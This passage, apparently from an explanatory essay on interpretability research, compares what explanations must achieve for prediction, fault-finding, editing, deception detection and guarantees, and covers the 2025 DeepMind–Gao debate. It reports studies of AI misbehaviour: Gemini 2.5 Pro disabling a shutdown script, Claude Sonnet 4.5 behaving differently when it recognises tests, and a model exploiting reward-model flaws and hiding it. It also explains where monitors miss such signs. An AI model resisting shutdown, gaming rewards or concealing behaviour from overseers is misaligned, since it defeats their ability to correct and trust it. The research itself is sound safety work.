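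*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that further training made NLA texts more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same.) It proposes training on the whole range of activations a text could describe, instead of a single best guess. In tests on three families of models, this method kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

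### What each purpose requires

An explanation with many false details can still help someone find a fault, but it is no basis for a guarantee. How much has to be known depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | What someone has to know | Tested example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a behaviour | The main cause, over a stated range of inputs | Removing one direction makes models stop refusing requests |
| Find a fault | One correct lead, and a way to check it | Russian answers to English questions, traced to training data |
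| Edit a fact | Every route by which the model uses it, and what else shares those routes | Replacing one country with another, with mixed success |
| Detect deception | The forms it can take, and how often the method misses each one | Models with a secret that researchers gave them |
| Guarantee that something never happens | A limit that holds for all inputs and includes the unexplained remainder | Only very small networks |

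*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses refusals as an example of predicting a behaviour. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a harmful request, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team's earlier paper on refusal confirmed this. Making the prediction doesn't require knowing how the model recognises that a request is harmful.

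**Finding a fault.** Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language, then searched the data and found such examples. This result would hold even if the rest of the NLA's text were wrong.

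Researchers can diagnose and fix some faults without looking inside the model. In a DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

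Someone editing a fact in a model needs to know all the places where the model uses it, but doesn't need to understand unrelated parts of the network. When researchers replaced "France" with "China" in a Claude model's J-space, its answers changed to match, but many similar swaps failed, possibly because the model used other routes that the swaps didn't reach. A lasting edit is more demanding because it changes the weights and can affect every later prompt.

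Partial knowledge of a model's internals can reveal deception but can't rule it out. Anthropic's safety tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Without needing to know how it recognised them, researchers found a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

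In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in July 2025, Nanda argued for using interpretability alongside other safety methods. The interview's summary suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to muddle through. This would work well against random misses, because five independent checks that each catch a concept 90% of the time will all miss it only once in 100,000. But all five will always miss a concept outside the 90% that the method can pick up, so the overall chance of missing a concept stays at about 10%. That gap would be serious if the missing concepts included a deceptive plan.

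Checking only some tokens can also miss signs that a model recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in Claude Opus 4.6 by using an NLA to examine 50 random tokens in each transcript. They found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested. On one evaluation, however, the NLA found fewer cases than appeared in the model's written reasoning. If only 1% of the tokens in an answer show signs of recognition, a random sample of 50 will miss them all about 60% of the time.

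Nobody can observe what a commercial model actually believes about being tested, so researchers try their methods on models whose secrets they already know. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. They applied a natural language autoencoder to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

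Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a harder task. A version of Claude 3.5 Haiku had learned to exploit known flaws in the models that score answers during training, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But when the agents could search only the pretraining documents, which described the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA didn't improve the results.

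**Guaranteeing that a network never does something** requires covering every input, but not always every detail. In the two-neuron XOR network, suppose each input can be any number from 0 to 1, and let s be their sum. The output is s when s is at most 1, and 2 − s when s is larger, so it can never exceed 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs. ARC did something similar for its smallest trained network, but the number of cases soon became unmanageable. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying "I just don't see a realistic world where we understand enough" for robust guarantees.

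### The dispute of December 2025

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team announced that it no longer aimed for complete reverse engineering. It would now start from a problem in making advanced AI safe, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team accepted that this was "in a strictly technical sense" giving up, but said complete understanding wasn't needed to reduce the risks.

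The team's main evidence came from its own work on sparse autoencoders. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations for a given number of active items, but couldn't say how a smaller error would be useful. It learned more from practical tests. It had expected a probe that reads a few dictionary items to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe on the activations, because its reasoning would be easier to interpret. This was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget information. In the Sonnet 4.5 tests, they did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

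Despite these results, the team still recommends the autoencoders for discovering things nobody has thought to look for. It cites a study in which they seemed better than ordinary probes at detecting personal information, though not in English-only data. It also gives broader reasons for the change. Reconstruction errors show no sign of disappearing, backup mechanisms make interventions hard to interpret, and most existing methods work poorly on models that reason at length or use tools. Meanwhile, newer models show behaviour that researchers can study directly, such as recognising tests.

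Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program with print statements. Each statement reveals a little, but together they can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who use one often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be quite different from present ones. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

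Gao disputes that ambitious research lacks measurable results. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they can start with weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. His example of progress is the weight-sparse models. The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small uses 1,664 channels, 64 for each attention head. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for tasks he considers roughly as complex. The test for the sparse models was also stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text, instead of over sentences made for the task. Gao grants that this compares specially trained models with an ordinary one, and that full understanding may be impossible.

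It is hard to say what Gao's "full understanding" would let a person do. Nobody could keep every detail of a large model in mind. A person could look up details as questions arose, but to be certain of an answer they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. If answers that are probably right are enough, Gao's aim is closer to the pragmatic one.

The pragmatic side has a different problem, which is that researchers may not be able to predict what a theory will be useful for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have done so before developing theirs. The DeepMind team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, and wants part of the field to continue with it. But the team thinks too many researchers already prefer such work, though it admits that this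 is hard to measure.

Both sides now have more evidence. On the ambitious side, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the claim to single weights, although it cites a 2026 post warning that circuits in such models may be interpretable yet unfaithful. Gao hoped to reach an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a 2018 model with about 117 million weights. Barez and colleagues say that keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. Parameter decomposition and Cammarata's work on neurons also belong to the ambitious programme, but neither has produced a complete account of a language model.

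NLAs fit the pragmatic programme well, although they come from Anthropic. Their developers judge them largely by whether they help with audits, and accept that they can't trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this approach, arguing that when a field measures only results, the work that survives is whatever improved the score, whether or not anyone understands more. It considers NLAs a failure both as explanations and as a way of monitoring models. The second judgment seems too harsh, since NLAs helped agents find a hidden objective without the training data.

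The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the successes so far, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It is willing to leave the messy rules unexplained if researchers can ignore them or limit their effects. Ignoring them may be fine for predicting a common behaviour or finding a fault, but a guarantee would require a limit on their effects. Nobody has shown how to calculate such a limit for a large model without first explaining many of the messy rules.
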